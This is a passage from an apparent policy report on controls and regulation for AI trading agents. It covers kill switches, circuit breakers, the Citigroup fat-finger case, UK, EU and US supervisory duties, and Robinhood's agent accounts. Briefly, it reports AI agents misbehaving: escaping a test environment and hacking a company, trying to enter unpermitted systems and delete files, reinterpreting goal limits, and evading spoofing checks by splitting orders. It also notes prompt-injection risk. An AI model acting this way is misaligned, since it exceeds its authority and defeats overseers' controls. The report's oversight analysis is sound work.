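| Every year | Review of the controls and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment, stress tests and a validation report that senior management approves |

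The cap on repeated executions is especially useful for agents because it would stop one stuck in a loop, even if each of its orders looked normal. After a set number of repeats, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

RTS 6's tests suit fixed programs better than agents. A firm must establish that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". Testers can work out what a fixed rule will do at any price, but they cannot list every headline an agent might read. The annual stress tests, which use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, check whether the systems can handle the load but not whether a false report would mislead the model.

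An agent can also change after testing. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a model or replace a data feed or an outside supplier, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Ang and colleagues' meta agent could cause this problem, and so could a supplier's update to the language model.

### The $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created a $444 billion order to sell 349 stocks. No AI was involved, but the error is a good test of layered controls because two regulators reconstructed it almost minute by minute. The amounts below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

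| Stage | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| Blocked on arrival at the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to a selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by further controls during the selling | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the order. Most of the rest stayed off the market because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it had intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

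A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the entire mistaken order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The London desk did not, but it did have a hard block of $2 billion on each stock. The mistaken order was spread over 349 stocks and averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, compared with about $166,000 for the intended order, so much of it was below the limit and passed.

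The trader also had several chances to notice the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all at once. One warning, at the bottom of the list, should have reported that the order exceeded $100 million in total, but because a data feed was down, it reported only that the system could not calculate the total. The missing data also caused the field the trader used to check the order's size to show minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected figure. A second pop-up then correctly showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

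This is evidence against relying on human approval. The person was a professional, the order was their own, and the correct figure was on the screen. A reviewer on the 400th proposal of the day is unlikely to be more careful. ESMA now recommends soft blocks that take some effort to override, such as typing the order's details again. These would be even weaker against an agent whose software let it dismiss warnings, because a program can retype an order effortlessly. Any limit that matters should therefore be a hard block for agents.

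The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. They also criticised another control that had become too loose. It suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and more than two years later nobody had reviewed it.

### The exchange's own limits

An order that passes the broker's checks is still subject to price limits at the exchange. US exchanges keep trades in each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the session. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

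For a share averaging $50, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. This protects against a sudden price move but not a slow decline, because the band moves with the average, so a share can fall 20% over a day without a pause. It also does not prevent the overnight jump in the earlier example, because the opening price sets a new starting point for the band. An agent also has to recognise a pause, which it may mistake for a calm market if its data feed keeps repeating the last price.

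Exchanges may also reject orders that are too large, and a rejection can itself cause a loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from May 2018, when Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They did not see the alert for the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

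The exchange's check had worked as designed on each order separately. An agent that buys one asset and sells another to offset the risk faces the same danger if a limit stops only one of the two orders, so its software should hold back or reverse the other.

### Stopping an agent that is already trading

A kill switch cancels a trader's open orders and stops new ones. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, so that they can use the switch selectively.

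An agent's kill switch has to work outside the model, by cancelling orders at the broker and withdrawing the agent's permission to place more. Typing "stop trading" into a chat window is not enough, because the model would have to process the message and follow it, and an agent that takes four minutes per decision might place another order first.

Cancelling an agent's open orders does not close its positions, and can make them riskier if one of those orders is a stop-loss. Using a kill switch during Claude's Bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena could have cancelled the order that limited the loss and left a $67,000 position with nobody managing it. RTS 6 requires firms to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions and for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A retail owner needs at least a simple version of this plan, covering, for example, which positions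 to close and in what order.

Someone also has to notice the problem. At Citigroup, the system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the colleague covering did not pass them on. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, then followed up four hours later.

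The trader found the error by chance at 09:07, while checking a junior colleague's work. The risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and growing, when it should have shown about plus $1.1 billion. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Faster alerts would have made little difference, because nobody acted on the ones that came. A switch that halts trading automatically when losses or positions pass a hard limit avoids the delay of waiting for a person to act, though it will sometimes stop an agent that was behaving correctly.

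### Halting the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers apply to everyone, whether or not their trading caused the fall. In the US, they depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. They stop trading in both shares and options, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
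| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The crash of May 2010 would have triggered the 7% halt, but the threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell slightly less than that. The New York Stock Exchange tested the present levels in a pilot programme and applied in July 2021 to make them permanent, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records. Rising prices never trigger these halts, so the rules would not have interrupted the jump that followed the false tariff post of April 2025.

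Halts give people time to check the news, find money for margin and decide whether prices have become cheap. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A halt is not meant to keep prices up, and the bad news was real, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that investors who feared being locked in had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities then suspended the system. The US levels are further apart, which leaves more time between a pause and a closure.

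Trading agents could bring back some of this problem. If many owners choose a 5% daily stop, as in the example, their agents will all sell when the market falls about 5%, and could push it towards the 7% halt.

### A market-wide switch for faulty AI

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She raised this as a research question, not a proposal. Project Logos can explore it, along with whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Seers, reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift from the Bank's long-standing position that existing rules were enough.

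The trigger is the hardest part to design. A large fall in prices is easy to measure, but US circuit breakers already respond to that, whatever the cause. An AI-specific switch would need evidence that a model was at fault. If thousands of agents sold the drug company's shares in the earlier example, their orders would look the same whether the trial had failed or the agents had misread the press release, and it might not be clear for an hour which had happened.

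Regulators would also need to know which model each order came from. An EU firm must be able to trace an order to one of its own algorithms, but agents at 50 firms may all use the same language model under different names. If every order carried a standard label naming the underlying model, an exchange could see when most of the selling came from one model, though this would not show that the selling was a mistake.

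An exchange can apply a fixed threshold automatically, quickly and predictably, but a person or committee would have to judge whether a model is faulty. They would be blamed if they halted a justified fall or waited too long to act. The model's supplier might know about a fault first, especially after an update, but would have commercial reasons to delay admitting it. A model that is faulty in London is probably also faulty in New York, where the Bank of England could not halt trading by itself.

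Even a correct decision to halt trading could harm investors. During a full halt, an investor who needs cash cannot sell, and one who has borrowed still owes the money. Some would sell assets that were still trading, including crypto, which has no halt that covers all exchanges. Stopping only the agents would let everyone else trade, but it would also remove any agents that were buying. In 2010, many firms paused their own systems for sensible reasons, and the loss of buyers made the crash worse. Allowing agents only to close positions would also remove buyers, because most investors own shares rather than bet against them, so their agents could sell but not buy.

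A temporary speed limit looks more promising. An exchange could cap the value of shares that each labelled agent may buy or sell per minute, which would slow a mistaken rush without completely preventing anyone from exiting a position. Citigroup's selling algorithm had a similar effect by accident, because its slow schedule gave the trader time to find the error before most of the order reached the market. A speed limit would be less useful against many small agents, each trading below the cap, unless the exchange also limited the total for all agents using the same model.

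## What regulated firms must do when an agent trades

When a trading agent at a regulated firm breaks a rule, the regulator holds the firm responsible, as it would for a faulty spreadsheet or a careless employee. Regulators fined Knight Capital over trades made by a forgotten piece of code, and Citigroup over an order one trader typed. Regulators call these rules technology-neutral because a firm's duties are the same whichever tools it uses.

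Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, confirms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that for US brokers this principle covers generative AI. He warns that agents may exceed the authority their users intended, but his article creates no new requirements. In Britain, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, setting out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

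Before anything goes wrong, a firm needs to put someone in charge of the agent, list all the agents it uses, test and monitor them, and keep records. It also needs a way to report incidents and some control over the companies that supply its models.

### A person who answers for the agent

Britain goes furthest in holding individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, every senior manager at a bank or investment firm has a written statement of the areas they run. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager if it proves that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

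If an agent sold options it had no authority to sell, a head of trading who had insisted on independent tests, hard limits and quick responses to alerts would have a good defence, even after a large loss. One who had approved the agent based on its supplier's demonstration probably would not. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised a technology supplier before a failed IT migration. The case did not involve AI, but most firms also get their language models from outside suppliers.

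The regime also covers staff below senior management. Each year, a firm must certify that the staff who approve trading algorithms, or material changes to them, are fit to do so. An agent that edits prompts and code, like Ang and colleagues' meta agent, could make a material change that no certified person has approved.

Lawyers disagree about how clear these requirements are. The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail financial services, leaves the regime unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman says it expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), a lawyer complains that the FCA's examples of good practice shed little light on what it expects. The complaint dates from 18 November, six days before the FCA's page on agents. The FCA also updated the examples, which appear in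 its *AI in financial services* (2026), on 1 December.

FINRA requires each broker to have written supervisory procedures and to put a registered principal in charge of each line of business. People primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy for shares must also register as securities traders, which requires passing an exam. Those people are usually easy to identify when the algorithm is fixed, but with an agent, one employee may write the goal and another connect the account, while the model generates the strategy. A cautious firm would register anyone who sets the agent's goal, instructions or limits.

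### Inventories and validation

A firm needs an inventory of its agents to supervise them. For each agent, the inventory should show who owns it, which model and data it uses, which accounts it can reach and what it may do without approval. The firm should update this last item whenever the agent's permissions change.

Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to keep a central AI inventory. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed the same in its November 2025 draft guidelines on AI risk, which explicitly cover agents. The guidelines would also have firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. A model would score much lower on reliance when it summarises research for a trader than when it sends orders. Singapore's guidelines are not law, but the authority considers how well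 a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risks.

Validation means that people who did not build a system check whether it works as intended. The standard text for US banks was guidance the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Validators were to check that the design was sound, that the model kept working as conditions changed, and that its estimates matched what later happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to get a model changed.

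The Federal Reserve revised its guidance in 2026 and left agentic AI outside its scope, but agents remain subject to supervision. A bank that uses them must operate safely and manage its suppliers, and the guidance still covers any conventional model that an agent uses, such as one that prices options. If the bank's brokerage arm sends the agent's orders to an exchange, Rule 15c3-5 also applies to those orders.

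There is a reasonable case for leaving agents out. The 2011 checks suit a model that forecasts loan defaults, because a bank can compare thousands of forecasts with results. A trading agent may need years of results before anyone can tell skill from luck, so a bank could complete the same checks and learn very little. But without common guidance, two banks may test the same agent in very different ways and each believe it has done enough.

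The Federal Reserve may also relax supervision of some AI. In a July speech, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported lighter regulation of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). An agent that trades a bank's own money would be unlikely to count as low-risk.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, British regulators consider that existing frameworks apply to AI, including SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles for banks.

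### Records, monitoring and incident reports

Suppose a firm's agent buys a chip maker's shares after reading a false story about a large new order. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator needs the text the agent read, its instructions and memory at that moment, the model's version and output, the results of the automatic checks, and the name of anyone who approved the trade. A link to the story is not enough, because the publisher may have corrected or deleted it. Rerunning the model cannot replace a saved output either, because the same prompt can produce a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

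According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's 2025 report listed only three uses of generative AI at brokers. The 2026 edition added a dozen and discussed agents for the first time. In it, FINRA encourages firms to log prompts and outputs and to record which model version they used and when. For agents, FINRA suggests monitoring which systems they can access, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must be involved. The AFM wants minimum records for self-learning algorithms, including their retraining history, any change to their objectives and every human intervention.

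Zhu and Cai say that even a profitable strategy may be unacceptable if nobody can reconstruct its sources, model version or authorisation.

Reading a random sample of these records is a poor way to find rare faults. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance that a reviewer who reads *n* decisions will see at least one such error is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a fault affects one in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about an 18% chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 3,000 to reach 95%. Software can instead pick out the trades most likely to matter, such as the largest ones or those based on a single unconfirmed report. A firm still needs some random checks, because the software will miss faults nobody anticipated.

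Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to send a first report within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. US banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. A FINRA member generally has 30 days to report after concluding that it has committed a significant breach of securities rules.

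These duties would probably cover an attacker who planted a false memory in an agent and diverted a large sum, but they may not cover an agent that lost $2 million by trading on a fake headline while every system worked as designed. Regulators might therefore never hear about a fault that many firms share.

### European law and outside suppliers

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on a list of "high-risk" uses that does not include trading. The financial entries cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, or that assesses risk and sets prices for their life and health insurance. AI that scores someone for a €5,000 loan can therefore face stricter duties under the Act than an agent that sells €50 million of shares. The list concentrates on threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the harm from a bad trade is mostly financial. In November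 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which would make little difference to trading desks.

Most of the requirements come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, and the detailed controls in RTS 6. A firm must tell its regulator that it uses algorithmic trading, and the regulator can ask the firm to describe its strategies and limits. The firm can describe an agent's goal, data and limits, but it may not know what strategy the agent will use next month.

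Under RTS 6, a firm stays fully responsible for trading software it buys. It must also have enough knowledge and documentation to comply with the rules, which is difficult when the software depends on someone else's language model. The AI Act helps because, since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations.

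A contract can fill some of the remaining gaps by requiring the supplier to give notice before it changes or withdraws a model, time to test the replacement, and prompt warning of known faults. A large bank may get those terms, but a small fund manager will usually have to accept the supplier's standard ones. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* notes that accountability is becoming harder to divide among firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers.

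### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It published the draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. The table uses the practice names from DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) and gives an example of how each practice could apply to a trading agent.

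| Practice | Example for a trading agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may trade, and with how much money |
| 2. Governance and accountability | One named manager answers for each agent |
| 3. AI risk management | The agent appears in the inventory and the firm's risk assessments |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | The firm updates its controls and staff skills as models change |
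| 5. Risk assessment | Staff assess the agent before launch and whenever its authority grows |
| 6. Technology selection | The firm uses a fixed algorithm if one would do the job |
| 7. Data governance | Staff check where the agent's news and prices come from |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | An agent whose decisions nobody can explain has tighter limits |
| 9. Performance management | Tests continue after launch and include false news |
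| 10. Human oversight | A person approves the riskiest trades |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Staff test for prompt injection and restrict the agent's keys |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The firm has a plan for losing its model supplier |

Regulation Tomorrow described the draft as having four practices for the whole organisation followed by eight for particular uses of AI, and the final version kept that structure. The main changes concern agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FSB now wants more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval.

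Agents had given policymakers reasons to worry. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB's case studies include tests at a large life insurer. DIGIT reports that agents in those tests could be induced to try to enter systems they had no permission to use. One tried to delete data files.

The FSB also removed a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". The comparison was somewhat useful, since an employee has a job description, a manager and limited access to systems. But a manager can usually rely on an employee to understand the purpose of an instruction. The FSB now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as Gemini did with Nof1's limit on "hold" decisions.

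The practices are voluntary, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design the draft to address risks from frontier AI models, though some of the practices would help firms respond to those risks.

### Where technology-neutral rules come under strain

The regulators' case for keeping technology-neutral rules is fairly strong. The existing rules let them act against Knight and Citigroup without first defining AI. A special rule for agents would have to define them, and a firm might avoid the rule by redesigning or relabelling its software. The FCA reaffirmed in June 2026 that it did not intend to introduce AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. The Mills Review accepts that AI will put existing regimes under growing pressure as it starts to act for firms and customers. The review recommends adapting those regimes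 in a "disciplined and progressive" way, according to Freshfields (2026).

Kurshan and colleagues argue that even periodic reviews cannot keep up with systems that change continually. A language-model agent's memory, prompts, tools and underlying model can all change. If staff edit the agent every week and each edit has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one serious fault within a year is about 41%. Technology-neutral rules can deal with this if supervisors require new tests after each important change. However, the firm would have to decide which changes are important, and it would have a commercial reason to decide that few are.

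For many duties, such as keeping a position within its limit, it is enough to know what the agent did. Its reasons matter much more when an investigator suspects insider dealing or manipulation, especially where the law requires intent, but the explanation a model writes may not describe what caused its choice.

With good records, a firm can run a more useful test of what influenced a trade. Suppose an agent bought a company's shares after reading a public analyst's report and a confidential email about a takeover. The firm could rerun the saved decision 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent buys 90 times with the email and 20 times without it, the email clearly influenced the model, regardless of its written explanation. If it buys about 90 times either way, the email probably made little difference. This test works only if the firm saved all the inputs and can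 still use the same version of the model. It doesn't show what anyone at the firm intended.

Shared suppliers are the biggest difficulty, because a firm can meet all its duties and still add to the risk that many agents sell at once. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB's draft warned about such correlated behaviour. But the 12 practices are for individual institutions. *Response to Consultation*, by the US advocacy group Better Markets, calls the FSB's list of risks comprehensive, but with the significant qualification "at the level of the individual institution".

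Some regulators can supervise suppliers directly. In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Direct supervision could make a model more reliable, but many firms would still be using the same one.

Technology-neutral rules are enough to hold a firm responsible for what its agent does. They can probably also handle changing systems and unexplained decisions, if regulators state more clearly what tests and records they expect. But they don't make anyone responsible for monitoring how agents at different firms behave together.

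### A sponsor of record

The AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", who must be a person or a legal entity such as a company. Its broader principle is that those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or benefit from an agent remain responsible for it. These could be five different companies, each of which could blame another after a loss, so a sponsor-of-record would give the regulator one party to approach first.

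Any sub-agent would inherit the regulatory status of the agent that created it. If a fund manager's agent created ten others, one for each industry, and some of them ran on another company's servers, the fund manager's duties would still cover all ten, even though no employee set them up.

Passing a limit to sub-agents differs from passing on a status because each copy of the limit raises the total they can hold. If the original agent may hold $1 million of shares and each of its ten sub-agents receives the same limit, the sub-agents can together hold $10 million. The firm would have to make them share the original limit and ensure that stopping the original agent also stops all of them.

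The proposal also depends on someone checking for a sponsor before an agent can trade. Brokers and exchanges can do that now because agents have to go through them. The AFM worries that more autonomous agents could create incentives to set up unauthorised routes around brokers and exchanges. If many agents bought and sold directly with one another, the arrangement might count as a trading venue under MiFID II and need authorisation. The AFM presents this as hypothetical and says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread.

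Having a sponsor makes it easier to find the responsible party but does nothing to prevent the error. It may also do little for the victims if the sponsor is a company with no money.

### Four layers of automated oversight

Kurshan and colleagues' "Agentic Regulator" is meant to catch errors as they happen. It would divide supervision among four layers of software modules. Some modules would follow fixed rules and others would be AI agents.

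In the first layer, blocks beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds. In the second, the firm's blocks would collect data from all its models and apply its policies and local law. Regulators would run the third layer, the anonymised monitoring for collusion described earlier, which would also look for signs of instability. Independent auditors would run the fourth.

The case study concerns agents that learn to spoof. A block in the first layer might stop an agent that keeps placing large orders and cancelling them. If the agent spread the orders across several accounts to avoid that check, the firm's layer could still detect the combined pattern. The regulator's layer could detect a pattern spread across several firms, and the auditors could check whether the other layers had worked.

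This design handles the problems described above better than a sponsor of record does. It checks behaviour continuously, and its third layer monitors how agents at different firms behave together. The blocks are separate from the trading model, so a firm could replace one when a law changes without rebuilding the agent. The firm could also reduce an agent's autonomy in dangerous conditions and restore it later.

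A system of supervising agents would be difficult to build. Anonymised data might show that two firms' agents were colluding without showing which firms they were, so the regulator would need a lawful way to identify them. Somebody would also have to validate the supervising agents, because they could misread a situation or be manipulated by an attacker, just as trading agents can.

The paper recommends libraries of standard blocks to keep the system manageable, but also a variety of components so that one fault or attack cannot disable everything. These aims conflict because, if hundreds of firms used the same standard block, a single false alarm could stop all their agents at once. That would remove buyers from the market, as trading firms' separate safety pauses did in May 2010.

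## Retail brokerage accounts that an AI can trade

Regulators know which firm to hold responsible when a bank runs a trading agent. Responsibility is less clear when a customer connects an agent to a personal brokerage account, because the customer sets the goal, an AI company supplies the model and the broker sends the order. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026 and released its own agents four months later.

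### Connecting an outside agent

The connection that Robinhood introduced on 27 May uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside software. Robinhood runs a server with functions the agent can call. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists functions for reading balances and live prices, simulating an order to see any warnings, and placing or cancelling an order. If a customer asks Claude or ChatGPT to buy Ford shares, the model calls the order function with the symbol and amount.

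The customer must open and fund a separate account, and the agent can trade only there. At launch, the agent could buy and sell shares but not sell them short, so a customer who did not borrow could lose no more than the deposit on trades.

The agent can see accounts that it cannot trade in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, holdings, balances and order history. Someone who gives an agent $500 to trade may also be showing it a $200,000 retirement account. A prompt injection could not make the agent trade in the retirement account, but might get it to reveal what the account holds. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

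Customers do not have to approve each order. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) said agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", but an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. Robinhood also has separate functions for simulating and placing orders, and its instructions do not require an agent to simulate an order first. Whether the customer sees a preview therefore seems to depend on the agent, or on the customer's AI app, which may ask permission before it uses a function. A stronger control would hold every order at the broker until the customer approved it on a phone.

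### From developers to every customer

Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, said in May that the product was for developers and people already used to AI, not for novice investors, according to Barchart's *Robinhood Markets Bets on Agentic AI Trading as Assets Climb*. Robinhood soon added options, and in July it was planning to add crypto, The Information reported. A later guide by the comparison site Finder lists both as available.

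In late September, Robinhood began giving its roughly 29 million customers access to agents inside its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which a user named an agent, chose one of two OpenAI models or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and gave it instructions in plain English. Users can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Robinhood also announced Loops, which let an agent check the market every morning or look for trades overnight. In late October, its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still described Loops as "coming soon".

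According to the same page, trade approvals are on by default, which is a safer starting point than the May version. But Finder notes that approvals were still rolling out. Customers can also turn them off, and anyone who wants an agent to trade overnight has an obvious reason to do so.

The Information reported in early July that people had signed up for more than 70,000 accounts, and Roberts reported more than 150,000 customers in late September. These figures are consistent with steady growth, although the first counts accounts and the second counts customers, who may each have more than one account. In mid-August, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) gave a figure of at least 50,000, which is probably an older count. Because it is only a minimum, it does not contradict the July figure. The article also wrongly dates the launch to July.

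Even the highest figure is only about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on a 27 October call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Divided among 150,000 customers, that is about $1,700 each, and less if more had joined since September. All Robinhood customers together have nearly $400 billion on the platform.

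Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per customer. Most of these transactions were probably requests for prices or account data rather than trades. A Robinhood executive told The Information in July that some customers used their agents mainly for research and others ran competing agents to compare their results.

### What the terms can and cannot settle

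Robinhood's terms state that the company is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions and that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. A spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do.

These terms probably work for an ordinary bad trade. Suppose an agent misreads a headline and loses $300. The customer had given it permission to trade, and the broker carried out a valid order. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that the customer is as responsible as if they had placed the trade themselves.

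However, a contract cannot remove the broker's duties under securities law. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the act, the SEC's rules under it or FINRA's rules. If an agent mistakenly sends the same order 50 times and the broker's systems fail to catch the duplicates, the SEC could penalise the broker under Rule 15c3-5 regardless of what the customer signed. Any claim by the customer to recover the money would be a separate dispute, and most brokers' contracts require arbitration for such disputes.

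Any dispute will require reconstructing what happened, which Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni quotes, expects to come before the question of who is liable. Robinhood says its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. That should be possible for agents in its own app, but with an outside agent, an MCP server normally receives only the agent's requests. The conversation that led to them stays with the customer and the AI company.

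Describing agents as unsupervised outside tools is also less accurate for the September product, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, connects them to data and puts the agent in its own app. The product page still carries nearly the same disclaimer as the May launch.

### Is the agent giving investment advice?

The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers generally have to register and must put their clients' interests first. The definition excludes publishers of general commentary, such as a newsletter that sends every reader the same list of shares. An agent that picks a share for a customer based on that customer's holdings would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

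Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be giving advice, and that it likens a customer who uses one to someone who asks the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for a general question, such as what a price-to-earnings ratio is. But a friend does not usually have permission to place the customer's order, and Robinhood plans to charge for the agents' use of the models, except for a cheap OpenAI model that is free until the end of 2026.

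Brokers have their own exclusion if their advice is "solely incidental" to brokerage and they receive no special payment for it. The SEC said in 2019 that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not solely incidental. It has not said whether an in-app agent with broad freedom counts as the broker exercising discretion or as the customer's own tool. The limit on discretion would apply only in the first case, and Robinhood would then have difficulty relying on the exclusion.

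Robinhood's registered adviser already runs an automated service that manages portfolios for a percentage fee. By late April the service had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, according to The Information. A customer could therefore get a managed portfolio from the adviser, or have an agent in the same app build one without the protections that come with an adviser.

If an agent does give advice, it is unclear who the adviser is. Lawyers writing on LexBlog say it could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys the agent, or a firm that licenses it to users. They think the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

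Whether someone other than the customer counts as the adviser may depend on who shaped the agent's investment decisions. A customer who writes a strategy and runs it on a general-purpose model can reasonably claim to be making their own decisions. The case for calling someone else the adviser is much stronger when a company sells a ready-made stock-picking agent for $30 a month. Robinhood's own agents fall between these two cases, because the company supplies the models and tools but the customer sets the goal.

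### Is the developer a broker?

US law defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. The closest recent guidance, issued by SEC staff on 13 April 2026, covers software for trading crypto assets that count as securities. It lists 12 conditions under which staff would not object if the software's provider did not register as a broker. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes that providers may charge users for each transaction but may not accept payment for order flow (money from trading firms in return for sending them customers' orders).

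A provider loses this relief if it has discretion, recommends investments or routes orders. According to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), software is safer when users control the details of each transaction, and riskier when it steers them towards particular assets or venues.

By that standard, software that turns "buy $200 of Ford stock" into an order is close to a permitted interface. An agent that decides to buy Ford falls outside the relief, at least if its choice counts as the developer's. That would not automatically make the developer a broker, because the statement only describes when staff will not object, and it does not cover ordinary shares. Still, it suggests that a developer who charges for each trade and lets the agent choose the asset has more reason to worry about being treated as a broker than one who sells a general chatbot by subscription.

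### Suitability and approval for options

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. The rule does not apply if the customer chooses the investment without a recommendation.

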